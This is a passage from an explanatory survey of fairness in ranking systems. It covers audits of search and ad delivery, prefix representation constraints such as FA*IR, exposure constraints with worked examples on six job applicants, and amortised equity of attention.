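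Google replied that its search shows people locally relevant results but does not "personalize results in this way based on inferred income levels". Both accounts could be largely true. A search engine that favours nearby colleges will show worse ones wherever the nearby colleges are worse, even if it never estimates income. Quillian and Phillips attribute 40% to 80% of the pattern to geography, and told the magazine that clicks, personal data and the colleges' own advertising also play a part. Simulated searches can establish that results differ from place to place, but they are weak evidence of which signal is responsible. The searches also included a location but not a family's income, so the income figures are best read as describing areas.

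Another problem is that graduates' earnings and completion rates, which are used to measure quality, depend partly on who enrols, so a college that takes many poor students may score lower than its teaching deserves. This would exaggerate the gap somewhat, but it would not explain why searches from poorer areas returned more for-profit colleges, which the *Washington Monthly* notes are more likely to leave students in debt.

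Advertising is easier to audit from outside, because anyone can buy an ad and see who receives it. Ali and colleagues (2019) and Imana and colleagues (2021) did this with job advertisements on social networks. Choosing a standard of comparison is again difficult, since an ad for a job that few women are qualified to do might fairly reach few women. According to Zhang and Kuhn, Imana's team therefore compared ads for similar jobs, such as selling jewellery and selling cars. Both need sales skills, so if women make up a larger share of the audience for one, skill is an unlikely explanation. Women may still be more interested in selling jewellery, and the platform's statistics do not show the skills of the people who saw the ads. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California later applied the approach to education. According to the *Washington Monthly*, they found in 2024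 that Meta's software was more likely to show Black users advertisements for "predatory" for-profit colleges. Ad delivery has since become the subject of court cases as well.

### What stays hidden from an auditor

When a man ranks above a woman with the same visible CV, an outside auditor can't tell whether the model underrates her or uses relevant information that isn't on the CV. For example, she may have answered fewer recruiters' messages. The two cases need different remedies, and only someone with the operator's data can tell them apart.

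Adjusting for visible characteristics can also conceal a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues compared men and women with equal experience, but Monster ranked more experienced candidates higher, and the women had slightly less experience. Multiplying the average difference in experience by the regression coefficient for experience gives a loss of about 2.4% in rank, nearly as much as the 2.9% that the regression attributed to sex itself. But women's job titles matched the queries better than men's, which by the same calculation gained them about 3.6%. Whether to count these amounts depends on whether experience and job titles are fair criteria for ranking, which a regression cannot determine.

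It is even harder to account for people who never appear in the results. Sapiezynski and colleagues had no record of who else was suitable, so they compared women's share of attention with their share of the list. Suppose 1,000 people qualify, half of them women, and the site shows 100, including 30 women. If those 30 are spread evenly down the list, the audit will find nothing wrong.

Auditors also have to guess who belongs to which group, usually from names or photographs. Random mistakes in these guesses make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. If a ranking has equal numbers of men and women and auditors mislabel a tenth of each, a true difference of ten places in average rank will appear as eight. A result near zero therefore doesn't prove equal treatment, particularly when software assigns the labels.

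Access to the system removes some of these obstacles. Bommasani and colleagues had the scores, self-reported race for the applicants who gave it, and an agreement that pymetrics could not veto the research. They had no independent measure of the applicants' ability, so they could count the people whom a model rejected for every position they applied to, but not how many of them would have done the work well.

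## Constraints on who appears near the top

The oldest way to make a ranking fairer is to set a minimum or maximum number of members of each group near the top, a rule called a representation constraint. Because a count over a whole page ignores the order, researchers usually apply the constraint to every prefix of the list, meaning the first place, the first two, the first three and so on.

### Scoring the prefixes

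Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, compare the protected group's share of the first 10, 20, 30 and so on places with its share of the whole list. Their normalised discounted difference, rND, gives earlier cut-offs more weight:

rND = (1/Z) × sum over i = 10, 20, 30, … of |share in first i − share in whole list| / log₂ i

Z is the largest possible value of the sum for a list of that length and composition, so scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Suppose a list of 20 people has ten women, three of them in the first ten places. The difference is 0.2 at the first cut-off and zero at the second. If the first ten places had no women, the first difference would be 0.5, the maximum, so rND is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

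A second measure, rKL, replaces the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions differs from another. It can handle more than two groups, and it changes more smoothly, which helps software search for a better ranking. The same list of 20 has an rKL of only 0.12 because the divergence grows slowly at first. A low rKL is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than an equally low rND. When Yang and Stoyanovich ranked nearly 7,000 criminal defendants by their number of prior arrests, the disparity by race was 0.23 on rND and 0.04 on rKL.

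Both measures ignore the order within the first ten, so the three women could hold places 1 to 3 or 8 to 10 without changing the score. They also don't show which group is underrepresented. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), which describes LinkedIn's system, points out that such a divergence is the same whether men or women are short by a given amount. The measures are still in use. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) applies rKL with cut-offs at 50, 100, 500 and 1,000.

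### Limits for several groups

An operator who wants to prevent a problem, rather than detect it with a score, needs a rule. In *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017) let the operator set a minimum and maximum number of items from each group in each prefix of the ranking, then look for the most relevant ranking within those limits.

If every item belongs to exactly one group and there are only maximums, a greedy algorithm can fill the places from the top, each time taking the highest-scoring item whose group still has room. Celis and colleagues proved that this gives the best permitted ranking for DCG and similar measures, in time roughly proportional to the size of the input. With two groups, a maximum for one also sets a minimum for the other, since "at most three men in the first four" means "at least one woman". For minimums and maximums together, Celis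 and colleagues give a slower but still efficient method.

The problem is much harder when groups overlap, as they do when each person has a sex, an ethnicity and an age. Once items can have three or more such properties, even checking whether a permitted ranking exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof uses the case where the list can include at most one item with each property. Filling the list then requires finding enough items, no two of which share a property, which is a known hard problem.

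Celis and colleagues also give a fast approximate algorithm for maximums, which works when there are plenty of suitable items. With three properties per item, it guarantees only a fifth of the best possible value and may reach twice each maximum. They expect it to do better on real data, where few high-scoring items have many properties. An exact method is practical if items have only a few distinct combinations of properties.

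Separate limits on sex and race can also put the cost on people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, or on one sex. Zehlike and colleagues' survey illustrates this with twelve invented college applicants competing for four interviews:

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's scores | 19, 18 | 11, 11 | 7, 7 |
| Women's scores | 16, 15 | 10, 9 | 6, 3 |

The top four applicants are all white, and their scores total 68. Suppose the college requires at least two people of each sex and one of each race. The highest permitted total is then 53, from the two best men (19 and 18), a Black woman (10) and an Asian woman (6). This selection includes the two best men but neither of the two best women. Choosing applicants with scores of 19, 16, 11 and 6 lowers the total by only one point and includes the best man, the best woman, the best white applicant and a top-scoring Black applicant.

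*Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (2026) considers the ranking that meets the constraints while reversing the fewest pairs in the original ranking. In *Fairness in Aggregation*, Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) combine several rankings, such as those from different interviewers, and give the first optimal algorithm for choosing a fair top group from them.

### FA\*IR: a minimum that allows for chance

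Celis and colleagues let the operator set the limits. Requiring the exact target share in every prefix cannot work, because only one person can be first, and even an unbiased process will sometimes put three men at the top. In *FA\*IR*, Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) therefore derive the minimums from a statistical test.

The operator chooses a target share p for the protected group and a significance level α. The test compares the ranking with one made by tossing a weighted coin for each place. With probability p, the next place goes to the best remaining protected candidate, and otherwise to the best remaining candidate from outside the group. (Yang and Stoyanovich invented this procedure to generate test data.) The chance that the coin puts at most m protected candidates in the first k places is the binomial probability

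F(m; k, p) = sum over j = 0 to m of C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j places out of k. A prefix with m protected candidates passes if F is greater than α, and a ranking passes if all its prefixes do.

Take p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, with women as the protected group. Three men in the first three places have a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%, so the prefix passes. Four men in the first four have a probability of 1/16, or 6.25%, so there must be a woman by place 4. At most one woman in the first six has a probability of 7/64, or 10.9%, which passes, but at most one in the first seven has 8/128, or 6.25%. A second woman must therefore appear by place 7. The same calculation requires a third by place 9. Because the minimums depend only on p, α and the length of the list, the software can compute them once and store them:

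| Target share p | First protected candidate by place | Second by place | Third by place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

To build the ranking, FA\*IR sorts the protected candidates into one queue and everyone else into another, each by score. At every place it checks the minimum. If the list would otherwise fall short, it takes the first person in the protected queue. If not, it takes whichever of the two queue leaders has the higher score. If all the women score lower than all the men, the top ten at p = 0.5 looks like this:

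| Rank | Minimum number of women | Candidate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0 | Man 2 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 0 | Man 3 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 1 | Woman 1 | 0.431 |
| 5 | 1 | Man 4 | 0.387 |
| 6 | 1 | Man 5 | 0.356 |
| 7 | 2 | Woman 2 | 0.333 |
| 8 | 2 | Man 6 | 0.315 |
| 9 | 3 | Woman 3 | 0.301 |
| 10 | 3 | Man 7 | 0.289 |

FA\*IR never changes the order within a group. Zehlike and colleagues measure the harm to individuals by the largest gap between a candidate's score and that of a lower-scoring candidate ranked above them. They prove that, among rankings that meet the minimums and keep each group in order, FA\*IR makes this gap as small as possible, first for the people left out and then for those on the list. Because each group stays in order, the number of protected candidates alone determines who gets in, and the algorithm places a protected candidate above a higher-scoring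 unprotected one only when needed to meet the minimum.

### Correcting for many tests

Testing every prefix gives a fair ranking many chances to fail. With the minimums in the last table, 66 of the 512 possible sequences of fair coin tosses for the first nine places (12.9%) break at least one minimum. α was meant to limit these false alarms to 10%, and the excess grows with the length of the list. FA\*IR therefore uses a lower significance level for each test, chosen so that a fair ranking fails 10% of the time overall. For 1,000 places and p = 0.5, the level falls from 0.1 to 0.0096.

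In a short list, no level gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%, because the minimums change in jumps. Lowering the level slightly moves the deadline for the third woman from place 9 to place 10, which reduces the rate to 11.1%. The next change reduces it to 7.5%. The original correction did not work for very short lists with a low p. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo, 2020) replaced it with a search for the table whose false-alarm rate is closest to α. For this top ten, that table has deadlines at 4, 7 and 10.

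### Job searches and other test data

In January 2017, a search for "economist" on XING, a career site popular with recruiters in German-speaking countries, returned one woman in the top ten, in first place. Women made up 27% of the top 40. With the uncorrected minimums, the top ten passes at p = 0.3, which is close to that share, because the first woman is not required until place 7. It fails at p = 0.4, which requires a second woman by place 9, and at p = 0.5, which requires the second by place 7. *FAIRSEARCH* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2020), which made the algorithm available for the widely used search software Elasticsearch, uses the same list to show how p determines whether the software intervenes.

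In the 2017 paper, Zehlike and colleagues tested FA\*IR in ten settings. XING's own scores were unavailable, so they ranked its 40 candidates by experience, education and profile views. The other data covered criminal defendants whom the risk-assessment tool COMPAS had scored, German borrowers, and results of the SAT, a US college admissions test. In four settings, including all three XING searches, the re-ranking changed nothing. These are the four in which it raised the protected group's share most:

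| Protected group and list | p | Share before | Share after | nDCG | Places lost by the worst-treated person on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans, 1,000 lowest-risk defendants | 0.5 | 25% | 46% | 0.986 | 319 |
| Under-25s, top 100 borrowers | 0.2 | 9% | 15% | 0.998 | 7 |
| Under-35s, top 100 borrowers | 0.6 | 24% | 50% | 0.991 | 30 |
| Women, top 1,500 SAT scores | 0.6 | 49% | 57% | 0.9996 | 365 |

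The last column is more informative than nDCG, which stayed high even when the six job applicants were in the worst possible order. Among the defendants, the average loss was 1.4%, but one person dropped 319 places. The team also tried an older method, which gives each protected candidate the score of the person at the same relative position in the other group. The largest individual drop was usually bigger with this method, reaching 393 places among the defendants, but it was smaller on the SAT data, at 241. None of these lists shows what recruiters would do with a re-ranked page. Zehlike and colleagues concede in their survey that studies in this field rarely justify their choice of data except by saying that it was available and had scores.

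The table also shows that a group's share can fall below p. With p = 0.5, African Americans got 46% of the places, because the test allows any shortfall that chance could plausibly explain. In a top ten, the allowed shortfall is much larger, and a share of 30% passes. To guarantee five women in the first ten, an operator would have to set p at about 0.7.

### What the count leaves out

A ranking can pass the test and still give the groups unequal attention. In the top ten with women at places 4, 7 and 9, the women's average exposure is 0.355, 29% less than the men's 0.497. The women have three of the ten places but only 23% of the total exposure. The six applicants in Singh and Joachims's example, with three men ranked above three women, pass at p = 0.5 without re-ranking, even though the women get 45% less attention.

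The test can also understate how much a person's position matters. A XING search for "copywriter" returned six men, then a woman, then three men. This top ten passes at p = 0.3, as the economists' top ten did. But its only woman, in seventh place, had a third of the exposure of the woman ranked first among the economists.

The test also checks each ranking separately, so it can miss a pattern that repeats across rankings. If fair coin tosses filled ten places (p = 0.5), three or fewer would go to women 17% of the time, so one such list is weak evidence of bias. If ten searches with different candidates each return three women in ten places, every list passes, but the chance of 30 or fewer women in 100 places is about 1 in 25,000. FA\*IR produces this pattern when a group always scores lower, because it adds only as many protected candidates as the minimum requires. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair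 Rankings* (2022) proposes drawing the order at random within the prefix limits, so that the same group need not always get the same places.

The coin is a poor model when a list includes much of the pool. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA\*IR*, replace it with drawing names from a hat, so that each person picked changes the odds for the next place. Suppose ten women and ten men apply and the top ten get interviews. The top ten would include three or fewer women in 17% of coin-toss rankings, but in only 9% of draws from the hat. At α = 0.1, a single test on the top ten therefore requires four women instead of three. They recommend the hat model especially when the list includes more than about a tenth of the pool or the protected group is small.

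They applied both tests to rankings of students at an elite university by grades. In one cohort of 56, students from poorer families made up 58% of the pool but were under-represented in most of the ranking, and both tests rejected the ranking. In another cohort, all the women ranked in roughly the top 70%, so everyone below that was a man. The new test rejected this ranking, but the coin-toss test did not.

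### Who chooses the target

The operator has to supply p because FA\*IR cannot calculate it. Zehlike and colleagues expect the operator to know already that the scores disadvantage a group on unreasonable grounds, and to take p from a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment, such as a diversity charter. They cite the US goal that 12% of workers in federal agencies should be people with disabilities, and Spain's rule that women make up at least 40% of political candidates in the larger voting districts.

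A minimum based on a group's share of the whole workforce offers almost no protection when the group is small and the list is short. With p = 0.12 and α = 0.1, the first 18 places need not include anyone with a disability, because random selection at that rate would leave them all out slightly more than 10% of the time. Correcting for multiple tests can only loosen the rule.

If no law or charter sets a number, an operator can use the group's share of the candidates who match the search, as LinkedIn does for its minimums and maximums. That share may already be too low. In the earlier example, half of the qualified people were women, but only 30 of the 100 people on the list were. Setting p at 0.3 would preserve the exclusion that happened before ranking.

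The obvious objection is that this is a quota. Woman 3 is in the top ten above and Man 8 is not, although his score is higher, only because of their sex. Zehlike and colleagues do not deny that the method favours a group. They call it a tool for "positive action", and note that such targets generally stop short of parity because qualifications can differ between groups for legitimate reasons. They leave the choice of p to a legislature or an employer rather than the programmer. This settles who has the authority to set a target, at least when a law sets it, but it does not show that the result is fair to Man 8, who had no say in an employer's voluntary commitment.

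Whether he has a good complaint depends mostly on whether the scores are accurate. If they underrate women, he may have been ranked too high, and the minimum roughly corrects the error. If they are accurate, he loses an interview to someone less suitable. FA\*IR can't distinguish these cases, because its test counts people and ignores their scores. The survey classifies FA\*IR as assuming that score differences between groups come from unequal circumstances or faulty measurement. The survey also warns against setting p too high. Ranking far more protected candidates than others at the top would make sense only if the scores were extremely biased, and then it might be better to discard the ranking than to repair it.

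Celis and colleagues had web pages and images in mind, and accepted that two equally good items could have different chances of appearing because of their groups. For this reason, they wrote that ranking people may need further thought. A minimum does less harm to individuals when scores are close or uncertain, because the person who loses a place was barely ahead.

A strict quota can also create a new imbalance further down. If 30 of 100 candidates are protected and half of all places go to them, the group runs out after about 60 places, so the last 40 contain nobody from it. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues suggest using a weighted random draw instead. Giving each protected candidate 2.33 times the usual chance makes the first place a 50–50 draw, and the group's share gradually falls towards 30% as the list gets longer.

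## Constraints on how much exposure each group receives

An exposure constraint requires each group's share of attention to be equal or in proportion to its relevance. A rule that only sets a minimum number of women near the top does not guarantee them much attention, as the top ten with women at places 4, 7 and 9 showed. In 2018, Singh and Joachims gave a method for finding the most useful ranking that satisfies an exposure constraint. Researchers still use it; *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), for example, applies it to the people whose work a recommender shows.

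### From probabilities to rankings

No single order of the six applicants gives men and women equal exposure. First place has a weight of 1, so even if the other two members of that person's group are in the last two places, the group's weights add up to 1.743, which is 12% more than the other group's 1.562. Singh and Joachims therefore use a stochastic ranking, in which the system draws one of several orders at random, so that exposure can be equal on average.

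Choosing a probability for every possible order would be impractical, since six people have 720 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. But exposure and DCG depend only on how often each item holds each rank. It is therefore enough to choose P(i, j), the probability that item i takes rank j, which means 36 numbers for six applicants. Each applicant's probabilities must add up to 1, because everyone gets a place, and so must each rank's, because every place goes to one person. If u(i) is the relevance of item i and v(j) is the weight of rank j, then

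exposure of item i = sum over j of P(i, j) × v(j)

expected DCG = sum over i and j of u(i) × P(i, j) × v(j)

Both are linear, meaning that they only multiply the unknown probabilities by fixed numbers and add up the results. A fairness rule can take the same form:

sum over i and j of f(i) × P(i, j) × g(j) = h

To require equal average exposure for three men and three women, an engineer sets g(j) to the weight of rank j, h to 0, and f(i) to 1/3 for each man and −1/3 for each woman. The sum is then the men's average exposure minus the women's. Maximising a linear quantity under linear conditions is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves exactly. One best solution for the six applicants is:

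| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Rank 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Man C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Woman A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last step turns these probabilities back into ordinary rankings. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any such table is a weighted mixture of single rankings. The software finds them by picking a ranking that uses only cells above zero, giving it a probability equal to the smallest of those cells, subtracting that amount from each of them, and repeating until every cell is zero. Here M stands for a man and F for a woman, with the best first within each sex. The ranking M F F M F M uses six cells of 0.5, and subtracting 0.5 from each leaves only F M M F M F, also at 0.5.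 The system can therefore choose between these two rankings at random with equal probability.

This procedure becomes slow for long lists. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022) puts the procedure's running time at roughly the fifth power of the number of items, so a list with ten times as many items takes about 100,000 times as long. For 100 items, the mixture may also need up to 9,802 different orders. The paper's method avoids both problems by working directly with the exposure each item can get, without calculating the item's probability at every rank. It needs at most 100 orders for 100 items, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of items. It sets a target for each item, and *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups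 in Repeated Rankings* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to groups.

### Three constraints on six applicants

Singh and Joachims call equal average exposure across groups a demographic parity constraint. The fair coin satisfies it by giving each group an average exposure of 0.551, and DCG falls from 2.647 for the sorted list to 2.636.

No other lottery that gives the groups equal exposure has a higher DCG, which can be checked by hand. Adding 0.015 to each woman's relevance and subtracting 0.015 from each man's leaves DCG unchanged as long as the groups get equal exposure, because the changes cancel out. The adjusted scores are tied in pairs, with Man A and Woman A at 0.805, Man B and Woman B at 0.795, and Man C and Woman C at 0.785. Sorting by these scores gives the highest possible DCG, 2.636, and the coin toss reaches it because both of its orders are sorted this way.

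Equal exposure does not reflect the men's slightly higher relevance. The alternative, which Singh and Joachims call a disparate treatment constraint, makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance. Average relevance is 0.81 for the men and 0.78 for the women, so the men should get 3.8% more exposure. Drawing the ranking M F F M F M 62% of the time and F M M F M F 38% of the time achieves this.

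Exposure matters to applicants mainly because it brings clicks and calls. Singh and Joachims's disparate impact constraint therefore makes each group's average clicks proportional to its average relevance. As in the correction for position bias, expected clicks are exposure times relevance. The constraint results in close to equal exposure because more relevant people already get more clicks for the same exposure. For the six applicants, the weighting is 50.04% to 49.96%.

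| Constraint | Chance of M F F M F M | Men's average exposure | Women's average exposure | DCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sorted list) | – | 0.710 | 0.391 | 2.647 |
| Equal exposure | 50% | 0.551 | 0.551 | 2.636 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 62% | 0.561 | 0.540 | 2.637 |
| Clicks proportional to relevance | 50% | 0.551 | 0.551 | 2.636 |

The click rule differs from equal exposure when relevance varies widely within a group. An operator could equalise exposure by ranking a group's least relevant members near the top, but that exposure would count for little under the click rule because those members would be seen but rarely clicked.

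The paper's names for these constraints, disparate treatment and disparate impact, are easy to confuse with the legal terms. In US discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than others. Singh and Joachims borrowed "treatment" from experiments, where showing an item is the treatment and a click is its effect. A system has to use each applicant's sex to satisfy their disparate treatment constraint, which could raise a question of disparate treatment in the legal sense.

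Singh and Joachims also tested the constraints on 25 news articles from two sources. In the sorted list, the highest-ranked article from one source was fifth, and requiring equal exposure moved it to first or second. The proportional rule changed very little because the sorted list was already close to proportional. A constraint's effect therefore depends on the original list as well as on the rule.

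### When no ranking is proportional

If the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same coin would still give equal exposure, although it would cut DCG by about a fifth. The linear program for proportional exposure, however, would have no solution. The men's average relevance would be about 40 times the women's, but even with all three men on top, their exposure is only 1.82 times the women's. The ratio can't go higher because the women have to appear somewhere, and even sixth place has more than a third of the weight of first place.

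Kletti and colleagues use a test for whether a set of exposure targets is achievable. The targets must add up to the total weight of the list. The smallest target must be at least the smallest weight, the two smallest targets together must be at least the sum of the two smallest weights, and so on. In this example, a ratio of 40 fails the test because it would leave the women with a total of about 0.08, which is less than the last three places' total weight of 1.174.

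Singh and Joachims suggest adding items that belong to neither group, which would let the system push the women further down. This is impractical with logarithmic weights, which fall so slowly that the women would have to be at about rank 10¹⁷ before their exposure was a fortieth of the men's. It can work if the weights reach zero, for example when the page shows only ten results, because the system can then leave the women off most pages.

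*Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (Singh and Joachims, 2019) makes a more practical repair by applying the rule in one direction only. A ranking breaks the rule only if the group with more merit gets more exposure per unit of merit than the other group. The sorted list with the very weak women passes, because the men get 0.88 of exposure per unit of relevance and the women get about 20. The original list of six fails, with 0.88 for the men and 0.50 for the women, so the solution for that list is still the 62/38 draw.

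The one-sided rule has a serious weakness when the scores are biased. Suppose the women are as good as in the original example, but a faulty model halves their scores, to an average of 0.39. The men's average score is now 2.08 times the women's, while the men's exposure can be at most 1.82 times the women's in any order. The rule therefore accepts M M M F F F as fair. It would have required a correction if the model had underrated the women only slightly, so it gives the least protection against severe bias.

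*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* describes a less strict rule, which sets a minimum exposure for each group. This constraint is also linear, so the same software can handle it. If the minimum is 0.5, the single order M F F M F M satisfies it without a lottery. The average exposure is 0.596 for the men and 0.506 for the women, and the DCG is 2.640. Someone still has to choose the minimum, as with p in FA\*IR.

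### Proportional to what?

Proportional exposure is appropriate when scores are accurate, and equal exposure is appropriate when scores differ between groups only because of faulty or biased measurement. Zehlike and colleagues call these two assumptions "what you see is what you get" and "we are all equal". Nobody can observe people's real qualities directly, so operators have to assume something about them. Independent evidence, such as later job performance, helps operators choose between the two assumptions.

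Even accurate relevance scores may be the wrong basis for allocating exposure. In *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) note that researchers developed relevance to make rankings useful to searchers, then reused it to measure what the ranked people deserve. They ask whose benefit the score should represent. An employer gains from seeing qualified people who will stay, while an applicant gains from being seen by employers who are likely to hire. The same applicant can therefore get different scores depending on whose benefit is measured.

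They also tested whether relevance inferred from clicks is reliable enough to use in dividing exposure. They simulated users who clicked mostly near the top, on two artificial data sets and one of Wikimedia articles, each with 50,000 items, and corrected the clicks for position. On average, more relevant items received higher scores, and the scores stayed fairly stable between runs. But the rank correlation between true and inferred relevance was only 0.09 to 0.27, below the 0.3 threshold they had set for trusting comparisons between items.

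Relevance inferred from clicks was much more accurate for group averages than for individuals. In the Wikimedia data, one group's true average relevance was 1.04 times the other's, and the inferred ratio was 1.02. This suggests that click data may be good enough for a constraint on groups even when it is too noisy for one on individuals. However, the test was easy because the groups in the artificial data were designed to be equally relevant and the simulated users were not prejudiced against either group. It does not show how accurate the inferred averages would be if employers clicked less on women than on equally qualified men.

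Proportionality also requires scores with a meaningful zero. Suppose a site converts relevance from a scale of 0 to 1 into grades from 1 to 5 by multiplying by 4 and adding 1. The order stays the same, but the average for the strong men becomes 4.24 and the average for the very weak women becomes 1.08, so the ratio between them falls from about 40 to just under 4. Grades lack the natural zero that a probability of relevance has, so applying the same rule to them can require quite different exposure.

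It is also unclear why exposure should be proportional to relevance. Singh and Joachims's 2019 paper lets the operator define merit as relevance, its square or its square root. For the six applicants, the ranking M F F M F M has a 56% chance with the square root, 62% with relevance itself and 73% with the square, but the women's average exposure only falls from 0.546 to 0.530. The choice would matter much more if the men's relevance were 0.8 and the women's 0.4. Men would then need 1.41 times the women's average exposure with the square root, 2 times with relevance and 4 times with the square, and only the first is possible with three men and three women.

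In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, Saito and Joachims (2022) argue that nobody has justified a linear relationship between merit and exposure, or any alternative to it. They also object that exposure counts the same no matter who sees the ranking. A site could show men to employers with well-paid jobs and women to employers with badly paid ones and still give both groups equal exposure.

Their main example has two candidates and two employers who look only at the first place. The first employer's relevance scores are 0.8 for Candidate 1 and 0.3 for Candidate 2, and the second employer's are 0.5 and 0.4. Total relevance is therefore 1.3 and 0.7. There are two first places to share, so proportional exposure gives Candidate 2 an average of 0.7 of them. The most useful way to do this is to show Candidate 2 only to the second employer:

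| Rule | Candidate 2's chance of first place with employer 1 | Candidate 2's chance of first place with employer 2 | Expected interest in Candidate 1 | Expected interest in Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 0 | 0 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 0 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Random order | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Highest product of interest | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

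The supposedly fair ranking leaves Candidate 2 worse off than a random order would. Saito and Joachims propose that a fair ranking should never do this, and that no candidate should prefer another's places to their own. They meet both conditions here with a method from fair division theory, maximising the product of the candidates' expected interest, which would be zero if any candidate got none. When places below the first also matter, the conditions hold only approximately, and only if every item has enough close substitutes.

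A supporter of proportionality could reply that both employers prefer Candidate 1, so Candidate 2 has no claim to do as well as they would under a random order. This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with chance, but not to the point about well-paid jobs, because a rule that doesn't account for which employer is looking can't protect a candidate's chances with the employers who matter most to that candidate.

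Other researchers have proposed dropping strict proportions. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) asks that items of comparable relevance receive comparable exposure, so an operator could treat all six applicants as equals. This avoids the choice between a line and a curve, but the operator still has to decide how close counts as comparable. For dating and hiring sites that want to keep their members, *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) argues that exposure in proportion to merit is at best a rough proxy for retention, because a fair share of exposure does not by itself make people stay. Providers also differ in how much exposure they need. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) observes that existing algorithms for provider fairness aim at equality, and describes allowing for different needs as an open question.

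### Fair on average, last today

A constraint that holds on average may still allow an unequal result in a single draw. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, consider two equally good candidates for one job. A coin toss is fair beforehand, because both have the same chance, but afterwards one has the job and the other has nothing. If the two compete many times, each wins about half the time, so the results become fair as well. A constraint on averages therefore suits an online shop that ranks the same products thousands of times a day better than an employer who fills a post once.

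The mixture of orders affects how unequal each draw is. If the coin toss is between M F F M F M and F M M F M F, the sex in first place gets 18% more exposure than the other. If it is between M F M F M F and F M F M F M, the table of probabilities is the same, but the sex in first place gets 33% more. The two mixtures are equivalent in the linear program, which uses only averages, so an operator who cares about single rankings has to check them separately. Both gaps are much smaller than the men's 82% advantage in the sorted list. For a stricter guarantee, the operator could draw only from orders within representation limits, as *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* proposes.

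The operator can also reduce the role of luck over time. Kletti and colleagues replace random draws with a fixed schedule that spreads the orders evenly. The site could approximate the 62/38 weighting by showing M F F M F M in eight of every 13 searches. Singh and Joachims recommend tying each draw to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same order. This is less confusing for the employer, but an applicant whose field has one dominant employer gets only one draw, however often that employer searches.

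One-off decisions are also harder to check. Singh and colleagues note that an auditor can test statistically whether thousands of rankings followed the promised probabilities, but can hardly establish that a single appointment was decided by a fair coin toss. They still prefer a lottery to an arbitrary rule for choosing between nearly equal candidates. They argue that picking a student with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is easy to defend but essentially random too.

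*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) defends lotteries on philosophical grounds, drawing on the work of John Broome. In Broome's account, a person has a claim to something if fairness requires that they get it, and they keep that claim even if someone else's is slightly stronger. When there is not enough for everyone, having had a chance gives the losers a "surrogate satisfaction" of their claims. A fair lottery should therefore give people with stronger claims a better chance, while giving everyone with a claim some chance.

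This argument supports a lottery among the six applicants, but not the one that the group constraint produced. Woman A, with a relevance of 0.79, is first half the time. Man B and Man C, at 0.81 and 0.80, are never first, and Man C is always fifth or sixth. If relevance measures the strength of a claim to first place, both men have stronger claims than she does. The constraint balanced the averages for men and women but didn't require the system to ever rank either man first.

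## Sharing exposure across many rankings and many users

A stricter aim than balancing group averages is to give each applicant attention in proportion to their own relevance. No single list can do this. The best of the six applicants is only 6% more relevant than the last, but first place has 2.8 times the weight of sixth, and two equally good applicants cannot share a rank. But over a series of rankings, a site can make up for an applicant's low position in one search with a high position in the next. Fairness judged over such a series is called amortised fairness.

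### Equity of attention

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, proposed that each item's total attention over a series should be proportional to its total relevance. They rescale attention and relevance to add up to 1 in every ranking, so an item's share of the relevance is also the share of attention it deserves. If A(i) is the attention item i has received so far and R(i) is the sum of its relevance shares, then

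unfairness = sum over all items i of |A(i) − R(i)|

Suppose two holiday hosts have relevance shares of 0.51 and 0.49, and searchers look only at the top result. After 100 searches, Host A deserves 51 units of attention and Host B deserves 49. If the site always sorts by relevance, Host A gets 100 and Host B gets none. Each host is then 49 units from their fair share, for a total gap of 98.

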